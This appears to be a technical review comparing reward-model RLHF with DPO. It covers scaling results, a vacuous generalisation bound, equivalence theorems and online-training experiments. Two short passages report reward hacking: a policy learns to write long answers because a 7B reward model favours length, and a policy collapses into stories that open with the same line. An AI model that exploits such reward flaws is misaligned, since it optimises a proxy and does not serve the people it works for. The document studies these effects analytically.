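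NVIDIA's experiment is closer to the setting of the bound, because Wang and colleagues fitted each reward model to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They built four, from 7B to 72B. Accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier test suite of comparisons, rose with every step:

| Reward model | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 91.98% | 93.22% | 93.56% | 95.15% |

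The share of errors fell by about 40% from the smallest reward model to the largest. The team then used the reward models to train the same 7B policy. The 72B reward model gave the best style-corrected ArenaHard score, and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25 than the 7B reward model did. On programming benchmarks, the choice of reward model made less than 1% difference. The 7B reward model tended to favour long answers, and the policy learned to write them. Training against it also required safeguards, such as a KL penalty, to stay stable, while training against the 72B model did not.

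Raychev and colleagues ran the most systematic study, on creative writing. They trained policies by online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for a prompt, a judge picks one, and the DPO loss pushes the policy towards it. They compared judges that give only a verdict with judges that first write out their reasoning. A separate 32B judge, called Gold, then compared stories from all the policies, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. For a 4B policy, the average rating over each run's five best checkpoints rose from 1467 with a 4B verdict-only judge to 1513 with an 8B one and 1630 with a 14B one. The policy's average ratings were less regular with reasoning judges, at 1488 with the 8B judge and 1437 with the 14B judge.

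For verdict-only judges, a formula fitted to all 16 combinations gives a gain of 136 Elo points for each doubling of the judge's size and 176 for each doubling of the policy's. On the usual scale, a lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons. Raychev and colleagues warn that these figures describe a sparse grid and should not be read as the causal effect of a further doubling. They also decline to conclude that judging is harder than writing, although making the judge larger still helped when it was already larger than the policy.

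We can't tell from this experiment whether a judge must be large to capture human taste in stories, because Gold both labeled the smaller judges' training data and did the final grading. The "true reward" was in effect a 32B network from the same model family, so larger judges may have won only because they were better copies of it. Gold agreed with Reddit readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote all of those stories, and no one checked Gold's ratings of the trained policies' stories against human readers. Very repetitive output could still get a high rating. In the run with a 4B judge and a 4B policy, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

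Two results limit how much of this we should attribute to size. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models, from 7B to 685B, could adapt to different users' preferences. The most accurate was an 8B scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which got 70% of pairs right. Training data and method can evidently outweigh a very large difference in parameters. *RewardBench 2* found that PPO results levelled off. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on that suite produced policies of similar quality, provided that they matched the policy's origin and training prompts.

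Within a single family of models, a larger reward model usually trains a better policy, and the improvement often continues once the reward model is larger than the policy. The effect varies a lot by task. These experiments also can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of pretraining, because a 72B model has more parameters and also learned more in pretraining than a 7B model in the same family. In none of them was a small reward model the statistically safer choice, as a bound based on the size of the class would suggest it should be.

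### The bound with 6.9 billion weights

The finite-class bound from the first section becomes simple if one ignores the small term for the failure probability δ:

permitted gap = sqrt( log|F| / 2n ).

Training error and true error are both fractions of comparisons, so they can differ by at most 1. Suppose there are n = 92,900 comparisons, a little more than NVIDIA's 82,000, which makes the denominator 2n equal to 185,800. If each weight takes 16 bits, it has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, and the natural logarithm of that number is 11.09. A class with d adjustable weights has at most 65,536^d members, so log|F| is at most 11.09 d.

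| Reward class | Weights d | Logarithm of class size (11.09 d) | Divided by 185,800 | Square root = permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known features | 10 | 110.9 | 0.000597 | 0.024 |
| Linear head on a frozen backbone | 4,096 | 45,430 | 0.2445 | 0.49 |
| Whole network | 6.9 × 10⁹ | 7.65 × 10¹⁰ | 411,900 | 642 |

With ten features, the guarantee is useful. A reward model that misorders 25% of its training comparisons will misorder at most about 27.4% of new ones from the same source.

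In the second row, the developer freezes the backbone before looking at the comparisons and trains only the head. Even if this reward model ordered every training comparison correctly, the bound would allow it to get 49% of new ones wrong, which is almost as bad as guessing. With a frozen backbone, the bound on the gap reaches 1 when the head has about 16,750 weights.

In the last row the bound permits a gap of 642 for a quantity that can't exceed 1. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*, because it is true of every reward model, however bad. To bring it down to 0.05, one would need

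n = log|F| / (2 × 0.05²) = 7.65 × 10¹⁰ / 0.005 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³ comparisons.

That is roughly 1,900 comparisons from every person alive. Lower-precision weights hardly help. With one bit per weight, log|F| would fall by a factor of 16 and the gap by a factor of 4, to 160.

DPO fits a policy with 6.9 billion weights directly to the same 92,900 comparisons, so its permitted gap is also 642. The reward model is slightly smaller because it has a scoring head in place of the policy's output layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 4,096 entries in the hidden representation, that layer has about 205 million weights, and removing it lowers the reward model's gap from 642 to 632. This difference is all that remains of the classical advantage when both models come from the same network, and it is meaningless because both numbers are hundreds of times too large to exclude anything.

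Using a smaller reward model doesn't make the classical comparison informative again unless the model is smaller by many orders of magnitude. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Comparisons from one ranking are strongly correlated, so it is safer to count prompts than pairs. With n = 33,000, the 6B reward model has a permitted gap of about 1,000, and a direct method fitting a 175B policy to the same data would have a gap of about 5,400. Although the reward class is much smaller, as the classical argument requires, the bound gives no reason to expect the reward model to be more accurate than the direct method.

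### What one may conclude from a vacuous bound

A vacuous upper bound is no evidence that a reward model will fail, since far fewer comparisons than the bound requires may be enough. For NVIDIA's reward models, with 82,000 training pairs, the permitted gap is about 690 at 7B and 2,200 at 72B. A developer who chose by the bound would take the 7B model, but the 72B model made 40% fewer errors on RewardBench. The bound is therefore a poor guide to choosing a size, although this result doesn't contradict the theorem, because RewardBench comparisons come from a different source than the training pairs.

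Even though the bound fails at this size, a developer can still measure how accurate a finished reward model is. For one function chosen without looking at the test comparisons, log|F| is zero and only the δ term remains. With 1,000 independent held-out comparisons and a 5% risk of failure, the measured error is then within 4.3 percentage points of the true error, whether the network has ten weights or 70 billion. This is why the Gold judge's 79% agreement on 1,000 held-out pairs is informative. But the classical theory was also meant to predict how many comparisons to collect and to explain why a two-stage method should need fewer than a direct one, and a held-out test can't do either.

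A sharper calculation over the whole class would not make the bound useful. The sum over all |F| functions is crude, since training would never reach most settings of the 6.9 billion weights, but large networks can also fit randomly labelled data perfectly, as earlier experiments on image classifiers showed. Suppose that coin tosses decide every comparison and that the network memorises the results. Its training error is 0 and its true error is 50%. Any guarantee that covers all functions in the class and all sources of labels must hold in this case too, so the gap it allows between training and true error cannot fall below 0.5 as long as the network can memorise the dataset.

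The natural repair is to apply uniform convergence only to the functions that the training algorithm tends to return. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined how far this can go. They first looked at bounds that depend on how large the weights are, or how far they moved during training, instead of how many there are. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units to recognise handwritten digits, using stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time and stopping once the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. As the number of training examples m grew, test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data makes the test error about 2.7 times smaller but the bounds nearly five times larger. The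 bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no choice of measure can help. A *two-sided* uniform convergence bound, the kind used throughout this calculation, limits the difference between training and true error in both directions. They constructed three learning problems, one with a linear classifier and two with very wide networks, in which gradient descent finds classifiers with a true error of at most some small ε. They then shrank the class as far as possible, keeping only classifiers that the algorithm would return on some training set and whose true error is at most ε. Even for this class, the best possible two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε.

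A set containing only good classifiers can have such a bad bound because uniform convergence must cover every classifier in the set, including those the algorithm never returns when it trains on the sample in question. If a classifier's true error is nearly 0 and the gap between its true error and its error on the sample is nearly 1, its error on the sample must be nearly 1. So for a typical sample, the set contains some classifier, learned from different data, that is right almost everywhere but wrong on almost every example in that sample. Nagarajan and Kolter describe the learned boundaries as largely simple but with "microscopic complexities".

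It is uncertain how much of this carries over to reward models. The theorem applies to problems designed to make uniform convergence fail, and none of them involves language or preferences. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Reward-model training often includes something similar. NVIDIA's team used AdamW, an optimiser designed to apply weight decay, and got its best results from a single pass over the data. A single pass also stops well short of training until the model gets 99% of the examples right. When labellers disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, a reward model that fitted 99% of its labels would have memorised a lot of noise.

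In ordinary classification, a class is *learnable* when some algorithm succeeds on every possible source of data, and uniform convergence is necessary for this. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this is compatible with uniform convergence failing to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular source. A developer fitting a reward model is in this particular case, with one training procedure and one population of labellers.

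The classical theorems about ten or 64 known features are correct and would apply to a reward model of that kind, but they don't support the claim that a 7B reward model needs fewer comparisons than a 7B policy. That claim may still be true if training tends to find simpler functions when it fits a reward than when it fits a policy. Because the two function classes are practically the same size, the evidence has to come from the functions that training finds.

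## The view that a reward model of equal capacity adds nothing

If the reward class is about as large as the policy class, the simplest conclusion is that a separate reward model is unnecessary. Rafailov and colleagues summarized this view in the subtitle of their 2023 paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Every policy already has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), so fitting a reward model and then searching for its best policy takes two steps to reach what the policy's log-probabilities could have expressed from the start. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that expressing the reward in terms of the policy works by "eliminating the need for explicit reward modeling".

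The argument is mathematically sound. For any reward r, the policy proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β) has r as its implicit reward, up to an offset for each prompt, so a learner that can choose any policy can represent any reward. The difficulties arise because a real learner chooses from a limited class of policies, with limited data and imperfect training.

### A reward model cannot add to what people said

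Another argument for the same view uses the data-processing inequality from information theory. If a signal passes through several stages, and each stage receives only the output of the one before, later stages can't contain more information about the source than earlier ones. In RLHF the source is the labellers' preferences. The comparisons record part of them, the reward model depends on the comparisons, and the scores for fresh samples depend on the reward model. Swamy and colleagues conclude that using a reward model as an intermediate step can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy cannot create any.

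Suppose labellers judge 1,000 pairs. Their choices contain at most 1,000 bits. The fitted reward model could then label a million new pairs, but anyone with its weights could reproduce those labels without asking a person. Swamy and colleagues note that, in principle, a learner with the reward model and enough computing power could calculate the optimal policy directly, without any samples.

The inequality is correct, but it only limits how much any method can extract from the comparisons. The same limit applies to a policy that DPO fits to them, and the inequality doesn't rank two methods that both fall short of it. Information can also be present in the data and still be hard to use. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku, where filling in extra squares makes the puzzle easier even if the original clues already determined the answer.

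A reward model can also draw on information beyond the comparisons. NVIDIA's 72B reward model brought knowledge from its own pretraining to policies of 8B and 14B, and the inequality doesn't rule out a gain from that. The argument is strongest when the reward model and the policy start from the same checkpoint and are trained on the same comparisons.

### Why both routes end at the same policy

Swamy and colleagues turn the idea into two theorems. The first theorem discussed here, "RLHF is MLE", has no reference policy. MLE is maximum likelihood estimation, which here means minimising the logistic loss. A policy's implicit reward in this setting is the sum of its token log-probabilities, log π(y|x), and R(Π) is the set of implicit rewards of all policies in Π. The central assumption is that R, the set of explicit reward models, equals R(Π), so explicit reward models can express exactly the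 scoring functions that policies can.

The proof begins with the fit to the comparisons. The two-stage method searches R for the function with the lowest logistic loss. The direct method searches R(Π) for the function with the lowest logistic loss on the same data. The loss and the set are both the same, so the minimiser is too:

r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y|x),

where r̂ is the fitted reward model and π̂ is the policy that the direct method returns.

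The two-stage method still has to run reinforcement learning. It maximises expected reward plus entropy, H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)], which is high when a policy spreads its probability widely. Write p_r for the policy e^r / Z, which would be optimal if every distribution were available. Since r = log p_r + log Z,

E[r] + H(π) = E[log p_r + log Z − log π] = log Z − KL(π ‖ p_r),

where the averages are over the policy's own responses. Z doesn't depend on π, so maximising the left side means finding the member of Π with the smallest KL divergence from p_r. Swamy and colleagues describe this as projecting p_r onto the policy class.

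For the fitted reward, e^r̂ equals π̂, whose probabilities already sum to one, so p_r̂ is π̂. Since π̂ belongs to Π, the policy in Π closest to p_r̂ is π̂ itself, with a divergence of zero. The sampling and optimisation in the second stage therefore return the policy that the direct method had already found.

This result holds even if both classes are too restricted to contain the truth, in which case both routes lead to the same wrong policy. It also holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they represent the responses the trained policy will produce.

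The companion theorem, "RLHF is DPO", adds a reference policy. The target of reinforcement learning is then π_ref · e^r̂, rescaled to sum to one, which can lie outside Π even when π_ref and π̂ are both inside it. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that, among all possible policies, the ones with the lowest direct loss, with and without the reference, belong to Π. Under this realizability assumption, RLHF returns the DPO policy.

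The extra assumption is needed because the definition of R(Π) leaves out the reference policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the definition and requires the reward class to match the set of functions β log(π/π_ref), up to an offset. The two methods then agree even if neither class contains the truth.

### Three responses with numbers

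Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Labellers prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, B to C in 60 of 90, and A to C in 60 of 70. The odds are 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 6 to 1, which the Bradley-Terry model can match exactly.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward r | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0 |
| e^r | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Policy without a reference | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Reference policy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
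| Reference × e^r | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Policy with the reference (β = 1) | 0.522 | 0.261 | 0.217 |

The two-stage method computes the rows of the table in order. It fits r, takes exponentials, and divides by their sum, 9, to get the policy in the third row. The direct method never computes r. Its predicted probability that A beats B is σ(log π(A) − log π(B)), which simplifies to π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). For the predictions to match the observed frequencies for all three pairs (0.75 for A over B), the probabilities must be in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, so the policy is again 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111.

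With the reference policy, the two-stage method gets its policy by dividing 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5 by their sum, 2.3. DPO requires the ratios π/π_ref to be in the proportion 6:2:1. The ratios in the last row of the table, 2.61, 0.87 and 0.43, are in that proportion, so DPO finds the same policy.

### Where the assumptions give way

The two routes produce the same policy only if they use the same β. In the same example, if the reinforcement-learning stage halves the weight on entropy while the direct method's β is unchanged, the two-stage policy without a reference becomes proportional to e^(2r), and A's probability rises from 0.667 to 0.878.

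Both optimisations must also be exact, which requires a minimiser that may not exist. If A had won every comparison with both B and C, the loss would keep falling as A's score rose, and the result would depend on when training stopped. Preference datasets often contain only one label for each pair. If a network can order every pair as labelled, the loss also has no minimiser, because widening all the gaps between scores always lowers it.

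For simplicity, Swamy and colleagues prove the theorems for unique minimisers. Of the theorems' assumptions, real data violates this one most plainly. Without the comparisons that involve C, every score for C fits the data equally well. With B's score at 0 and A's at 1.1, the policy without a reference chooses C less than 0.2% of the time if the reward model gives C a score of −5, but 97% of the time if the score is 5. In a later version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues restate the theorems for whole sets of solutions, so that the two routes have the same set of optimal policies. This repairs the mathematics, but training still produces only one policy. Almost every possible response to a real prompt is like C, because no labeller ever saw it. Two networks that fit the comparisons equally well can give different scores to nearly everything the policy might write, and the theorem doesn't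 determine which network training will produce.

### Unlimited data, imperfect classes

Shi and colleagues still assume exact optimisation and give both methods unlimited comparisons of responses drawn from the reference policy. They then examine the case where a model class lacks the function it should contain, judging each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Better method |
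|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither: both reach the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | A tie if the classes match, otherwise either can win |

When the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class doesn't contain the optimal policy, RLHF recovers the true reward and then finds the best policy in its class, while DPO may not find that policy. In Shi and colleagues' construction, two good responses each have a reward of 12 and a bad one has 0. The reference policy chooses all three equally often, and β is 1. In every policy in the class, the log-probability of the bad response is halfway between those of the good ones, which differ by at most 4.

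The way to avoid the bad response is to favour one good response heavily over the other. RLHF does this, putting 87% of the probability on one good response and 12% on the bad one. DPO fits the comparisons, in which the two good responses are equally popular, so it gives them equal probability. The constraint then gives the bad response the same share, one third. On Shi and colleagues' measure, RLHF scores about 9.9 and DPO scores 8.

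When the constraint applies to the reward class instead, DPO does better than reinforcement learning, and the warning about losing information in the reward model is justified. The reward model must score the bad response halfway between two equally good ones, so the best it can do is score all three the same. Reinforcement learning on a constant reward returns the reference policy, which scores 8. DPO, with an unrestricted policy class, almost never chooses the bad response and scores about 11.6.

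If neither the reward class nor the policy class contains the truth and the two classes don't match, there is no general rule for whether RLHF or DPO does better, even if one class contains the other. Some of the proofs show only that the ranking can reverse. In one example, the reward class consists of a single function that wrongly prefers one of two equally good responses, and RLHF wins by 0.729 to 0.667 because this error steers the policy away from the bad response. In another, a richer reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, but only by about five millionths of the reward for a good response. These examples don't show how often either method loses in practice, or by how much.

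### When fresh comparisons beat both methods

When the reward and policy classes match but both are misspecified, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, as the equivalence theorem predicts, but online DPO can do better than both. In Shi and colleagues' version of online DPO, the policy generates new pairs of responses, which are labelled with the true preferences. Their example keeps the constraint on log-probabilities but gives the responses rewards of 24, 12 and 0. Ordinary DPO and RLHF choose the best response about 59% of the time, and online DPO chooses it 87% of the time. On the measure used above, ordinary DPO and RLHF score about 15.6, and online DPO scores about 20.3.

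Under the constraint, a policy cannot both strongly favour the best response and rank the other two correctly. Ordinary DPO compromises between these goals because a third of the unequal pairs in its data compare the other two responses. Online DPO samples those pairs less often as it shifts probability to the best response, so it no longer has to compromise.

This doesn't contradict the data-processing argument, because the labels on the new pairs are new information about preferences. It also isn't evidence for a separate reward model. When Swamy and colleagues compare online and offline DPO, they use a learned reward model to label the samples, so the policy receives no new human judgments. Even true labels on new pairs don't always help. In the example with two equally good responses, online DPO ends at the same uniform policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling rule that other researchers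 designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

### The checks on GPT-2-large

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They treated an existing harmlessness scorer, built on the same model, as the true reward. They trained the whole network for the strong policy class and froze the first half of its layers for the weak one. The strong reward model was the scorer itself. For the weak one, they trained only the last block and a linear head on comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers. They trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000 and repeated each run with three random seeds.

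RLHF did better than DPO when the reward model was strong and the policy was weak, and DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the policy was strong. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being less expressive than the policy. When both were strong, the researchers tested the true reward multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4, and online DPO fell further behind RLHF as the reward grew. They had predicted this too, because the approximation that links the online DPO loss to the RLHF objective gets worse for large rewards.

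The results point in the direction the theory predicts, but the experimental design made two of them likely in advance. In the strong-reward runs, RLHF received the true scorer and didn't have to learn it from comparisons. In the weak-reward runs, the true scorer labelled DPO's samples, while RLHF had to rely on a mostly frozen imitation of it. Freezing layers shrinks a model class, but nobody can verify that the full network contains the optimal policy or that the half-frozen one doesn't. The run with a weak policy and a weak reward model used unequal classes, so only the proofs support the claims that RLHF and DPO tie when their classes match and that online DPO outperforms both.

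### Equal size does not mean the same functions

The argument that an equal-sized reward model adds nothing assumes that sharing an architecture makes R = R(Π). Swamy and colleagues assume this when they add a linear layer to the checkpoint from which DPO also starts and call the result a "relatively faithful implementation" of the matched setting. But models with the same number of parameters can represent different sets of functions. For example, a + bx and a + bx² both have two parameters, a and b, but share only the constant functions.

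An explicit reward model computes its score once, from the finished response. An implicit reward model adds up one log-probability for each token, and the network computes each one without access to the later tokens. The two calculations use nearly the same weights in different ways. Their ranges also differ, because a log-probability can't exceed zero and the probabilities of all the responses must sum to one, while an explicit score can be any number. An offset for each prompt removes the difference in range but not the difference in what the network has to compute.

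In a small example, responses have two tokens, each a or b, and the rewards are 0 for aa, 2 for ab, 1 for ba and 1 for bb. A scoring head only needs to output these four numbers. The soft-optimal policy must first assign a probability to each starting token, in proportion to the sum of e^r over all responses that begin with it. The sums are 1 + 7.39 = 8.39 for a and 2.72 + 2.72 = 5.44 for b, so the probability of a is 0.61. With responses of 53 tokens, the limit in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, and a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum for a single first token would have 50,000^52 terms. The policy network can't compute this sum, so its weights must encode a good approximation to the answer.

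Swamy and colleagues point out that a policy's token scores act as a soft Q-function, which measures how good a token is, taking into account everything that might follow it. Converting a Q-function into a policy takes only an exponential and a rescaling, but converting a reward into either of them means solving a reinforcement-learning problem. Shi and colleagues add that with a reference policy, the target for each token also depends on how likely the reference is to produce each possible continuation. They argue that a policy is therefore more likely than a reward model of the same size to be unable to represent the function it needs. This is plausible, but it hasn't been proved for transformers, and no one has shown that the set of functions either model can represent contains the other's.

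The premise holds for linear rewards and log-linear policies that use the same features of the whole response. Shi and colleagues note that the optimal weights are then the same and that neither method needs more data than the other. A language model falls outside this case because it rescales its probabilities at every token rather than once for the whole response.

The equivalence theorems are therefore compatible with the better results that Swamy and colleagues and others report for two-stage training with fresh samples. Those results show that at least one of the theorems' assumptions fails in practice. It could be that the two sets of functions match, that the optimisation is exact, or that the solution is unique, and we can't tell which from the theorems.

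## The view that large reward models still learn simple functions

Swamy and colleagues explain why two-stage training does better than their equivalence theorems predict by arguing that training can pick a simple function from a very large reward class. The relevant measure would then be the reward model's *effective complexity*, meaning how complicated the learned function is, rather than its number of parameters. If they are right, the classical argument still holds without assuming a small reward class.

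The hypothesis requires a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that judging a response is easier than producing a good one. It also requires that training need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even when both belong to the same large class. If both conditions hold, fitting a reward model to comparisons should find a reward in some simple subset of R, called R_sim, and reinforcement learning should return a policy that is optimal for that reward. The procedure can then only end at a policy in Π(R_sim), the set of policies that are optimal for some reward in R_sim, so the comparisons only have to single out one of these, while a direct method has to choose from all of Π.

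In the maze, Π(R_sim) would be the short list of policies that are each planned for one possible exit. A designer restricted the learner to rewards with a single exit. Nobody restricts a language model's reward in this way, so the restriction would have to come from training.

In learning theory, *proper learning* searches only the class that contains the target, while *improper learning* searches a larger one. Improper learning can save computation, but it may require many more examples. Swamy and colleagues describe the two-stage method as the most convenient known way to learn a policy properly.

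Proponents of this view base their argument that judging is easier than generating on complexity theory. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but can't always find quickly. This doesn't establish that summarising a Reddit post is such a problem, so the gap between judging and generating has to be shown separately for each task.

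### What Theorem 3.1 proves

The formal part of the hypothesis is Theorem 3.1, which concerns two procedures that use the same set of comparisons. The two-stage procedure finds the reward in R_sim with the lowest logistic loss, then finds the policy in Π that maximises this reward plus entropy. The direct procedure finds the policy in Π(R_sim) whose implicit reward, log π(y|x), has the lowest logistic loss. By the theorem, both procedures return the same policy if Π contains the exact soft-optimal policy for the fitted reward and R_sim contains the implicit reward of the directly fitted policy.

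The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the two policies differ and the minimisers are unique. Then the direct policy has a strictly lower loss than the two-stage policy, because it has the lowest loss in Π(R_sim). The two-stage policy's implicit reward equals the fitted reward up to an offset for each prompt, so the two have the same loss. The direct policy's implicit reward would therefore fit the comparisons better than the fitted reward does, which is impossible because both belong to R_sim and the fitted reward has the lowest loss there.

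For the three responses from the previous section, suppose R_sim contains only rewards that give C a score of 0, B a score of θ and A a score of 2θ, for some number θ. The best fit to the same comparisons is θ = 0.90, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.635, 0.259 and 0.106. A direct method finds the same probabilities if it can only use policies whose probabilities fall by the same factor from A to B as from B to C. Without that restriction, it finds 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111, as before.

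Theorem 3.1 equates two estimators but does not prove a gap in sample complexity. It doesn't involve the number of comparisons or any measure of simplicity. R_sim can be any subset of R that meets the theorem's conditions, even one made up of very complicated rewards. The theorem also assumes that the first stage searches only R_sim, whereas real training searches all of R.

A proof that the two-stage method needs fewer comparisons would have to show that training nearly always returns a reward from a small set fixed in advance, and that direct training has no equally small set of its own. Under the finite-class bound, with 92,900 comparisons and a permitted gap of 5 percentage points, log|R_sim| can be at most about 465. Given the pretrained network, 84 bytes would have to be enough to specify any reward in the set. Swamy and colleagues don't estimate the size of R_sim.

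### Why a policy is harder to compute than a reward

Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward and its soft-optimal policy can determine each other and still differ greatly in complexity. Their argument uses the soft Q-function mentioned in the previous section. For a possible next token a after a partial response s, it is

Q(s, a) = log Σ e^(r(y)), summed over all complete responses y that begin with s followed by a.

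The probability of the token is then

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)), summed over all possible next tokens a′.

In the earlier example with two-token responses, Q is log 8.39 = 2.13 for starting with a and log 5.44 = 1.69 for starting with b. Taking exponentials and rescaling gives the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.50 and −0.93, which are the Q-values minus 2.63. Converting between Q and π therefore takes one easy operation per token.

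Calculating Q from the reward requires summing over every possible ending. In a maze, many routes pass through the same cell, so a planner can avoid most of this work by computing the cell's value once and reusing it. This generally isn't possible for text, because every different sequence of tokens is a new state, and the number of states is multiplied by the vocabulary size at each step.

Suppose a prompt gives the product of two very large primes and asks for the smaller prime. A short program can score a finished answer by dividing. But the correct Q-value for the first digit is high only if some answer starting with that digit divides the product, so a policy that computes it correctly has in effect factored the number. Nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

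Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO's loss looks like a reward model's, but that DPO has to learn a more complicated function because a language model's token scores act as a soft Q-function. An explicit reward model can learn the simpler rule. Razin and colleagues dispute that this argument extends to ranking accuracy, because they trained implicit reward models that recognised Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes that visit every point of a graph once) but could not produce any.

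A reward and its soft-optimal policy rank complete responses identically, so neither is simpler as a ranking. Any difference in simplicity must come from how a network computes the ranking. The hypothesis holds only if the ranking is simple to compute once, at the end of the response, but complicated to build up token by token.

### Why a large network might prefer simple functions

Swamy and colleagues don't test whether training favours simple functions. They cite several lines of earlier research, which vary a lot in strength.

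The firmest results are about the training algorithm. When a linear classifier can separate its training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges towards the separator with the widest margin, even though infinitely many others also classify every example correctly. This theorem covers a reward model with a frozen backbone, because fitting the head is then logistic regression on differences of features. But the theorem assumes separable data and describes the limit of very long training, while developers often train reward models for a single pass on labels that people disagree about. Related theorems cover matrix problems and some shallow networks.

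Double descent is a well-documented pattern in which test error rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls as the network grows further. It shows that extra parameters needn't hurt, but not that the larger network has learned a simpler function. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Researchers have shown this clearly for functions of a few numerical inputs, but it is unclear what "slowly varying" means for a judgement about text.

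Some experiments on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, test the hypothesis more directly. Small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic sometimes memorise the examples first and switch to the general rule much later. One explanation is that the general rule achieves the same confidence with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Other researchers found that transformers trained on short inputs tend to handle longer ones if the task can be solved by a short program in a language designed to match what transformers can compute. These results link simplicity to what transformers learn, but they come from artificial tasks and networks trained from scratch.

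For very wide two-layer networks, theorists have also proved a bound that depends on how well the labels fit the structure of the data, not on the number of parameters. The weakest support is a 2023 social-media post by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who described it as an intuition that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that favours hypotheses with short programs.

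None of this work concerns reward models fine-tuned from a pretrained language model. For those models, "simple" would have to mean a simple change to what the checkpoint already computes, and a preference that is complicated to state in full may be simple in that sense. A simple reward can also be incorrect. For example, NVIDIA's 7B reward model partly learned the very simple rule that longer responses are better.

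A general bias towards simplicity isn't enough to support the hypothesis, because DPO trains the same kind of network with the same kind of algorithm and should also benefit from that bias. The bias favours the two-stage method only if the simplest explicit reward that fits the comparisons is simpler for the network to represent than the simplest policy that fits them.

### The experiments on Reddit summaries

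Swamy and colleagues tested their ideas on the Reddit summaries. They first fine-tuned each Pythia model on about 117,000 summaries, and all policies and reward models of a given size started from the resulting supervised checkpoint. The training that followed used 92,900 human comparisons, the same number as in the bound calculation above.

The researchers used the DPO loss with the same optimiser and settings for offline and online training, so that the two would differ only in their data. Before online training started, the policy generated all the summaries for it in one batch, 25 for each prompt. An explicit reward model ranked each prompt's summaries, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written references on 600 prompts, and the researchers averaged the results over three training seeds.

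The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the reference. The last column comes from a separate test in which GPT-4o also supplied the training labels.

| Training | 1.4B, human labels | 2.8B, human labels | 1.4B, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 26.2 | 30.5 | – |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – | – |
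| Online DPO from the supervised checkpoint | 56.1 | 60.8 | 58.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 | 65.2 |

With human labels and the same starting point, online DPO's win rate was 6.4 points higher than offline DPO's at 1.4B and 5.9 points higher at 2.8B. The sampling error of one win rate is about 2 points with 600 prompts, so a gap that appears at both sizes is probably real. Extra training doesn't explain the gap, because running online DPO after offline DPO takes as many policy updates as two passes of offline DPO, and at 1.4B it scored 7.1 points higher. Swamy and colleagues also tuned the offline baseline until it scored well above earlier published results. To check GPT-4o's judgments, they calculated the regularised likelihood that both methods are meant to improve, and online training still helped.

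The researchers say only the training data changed, but that data changed in several ways. A human comparison pairs two summaries that may be about equally good, and labellers disagree on roughly a quarter of such pairs. An online pair contains the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 25, and its label follows one consistent rule. Clearer contrasts and less noise could help DPO even if the reward model were as complicated as the policy. Running DPO on the original human pairs, relabelled by the reward model, would have isolated the effect of the labels.

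### Five rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues consider five other explanations for the online gain. One is that responses from the policy's own distribution are more useful to learn from. They answer that explanation with the data-processing argument rather than an experiment, although their Sudoku comparison shows that redundant information can still help.

Another explanation, from coverage theory, is that offline methods can't keep the policy close to the reference on responses missing from the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But they point out that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap between offline and online methods in earlier studies, and that online methods also perform better on tasks where staying close to the reference matters little. Their own offline and online runs used the same regulariser.

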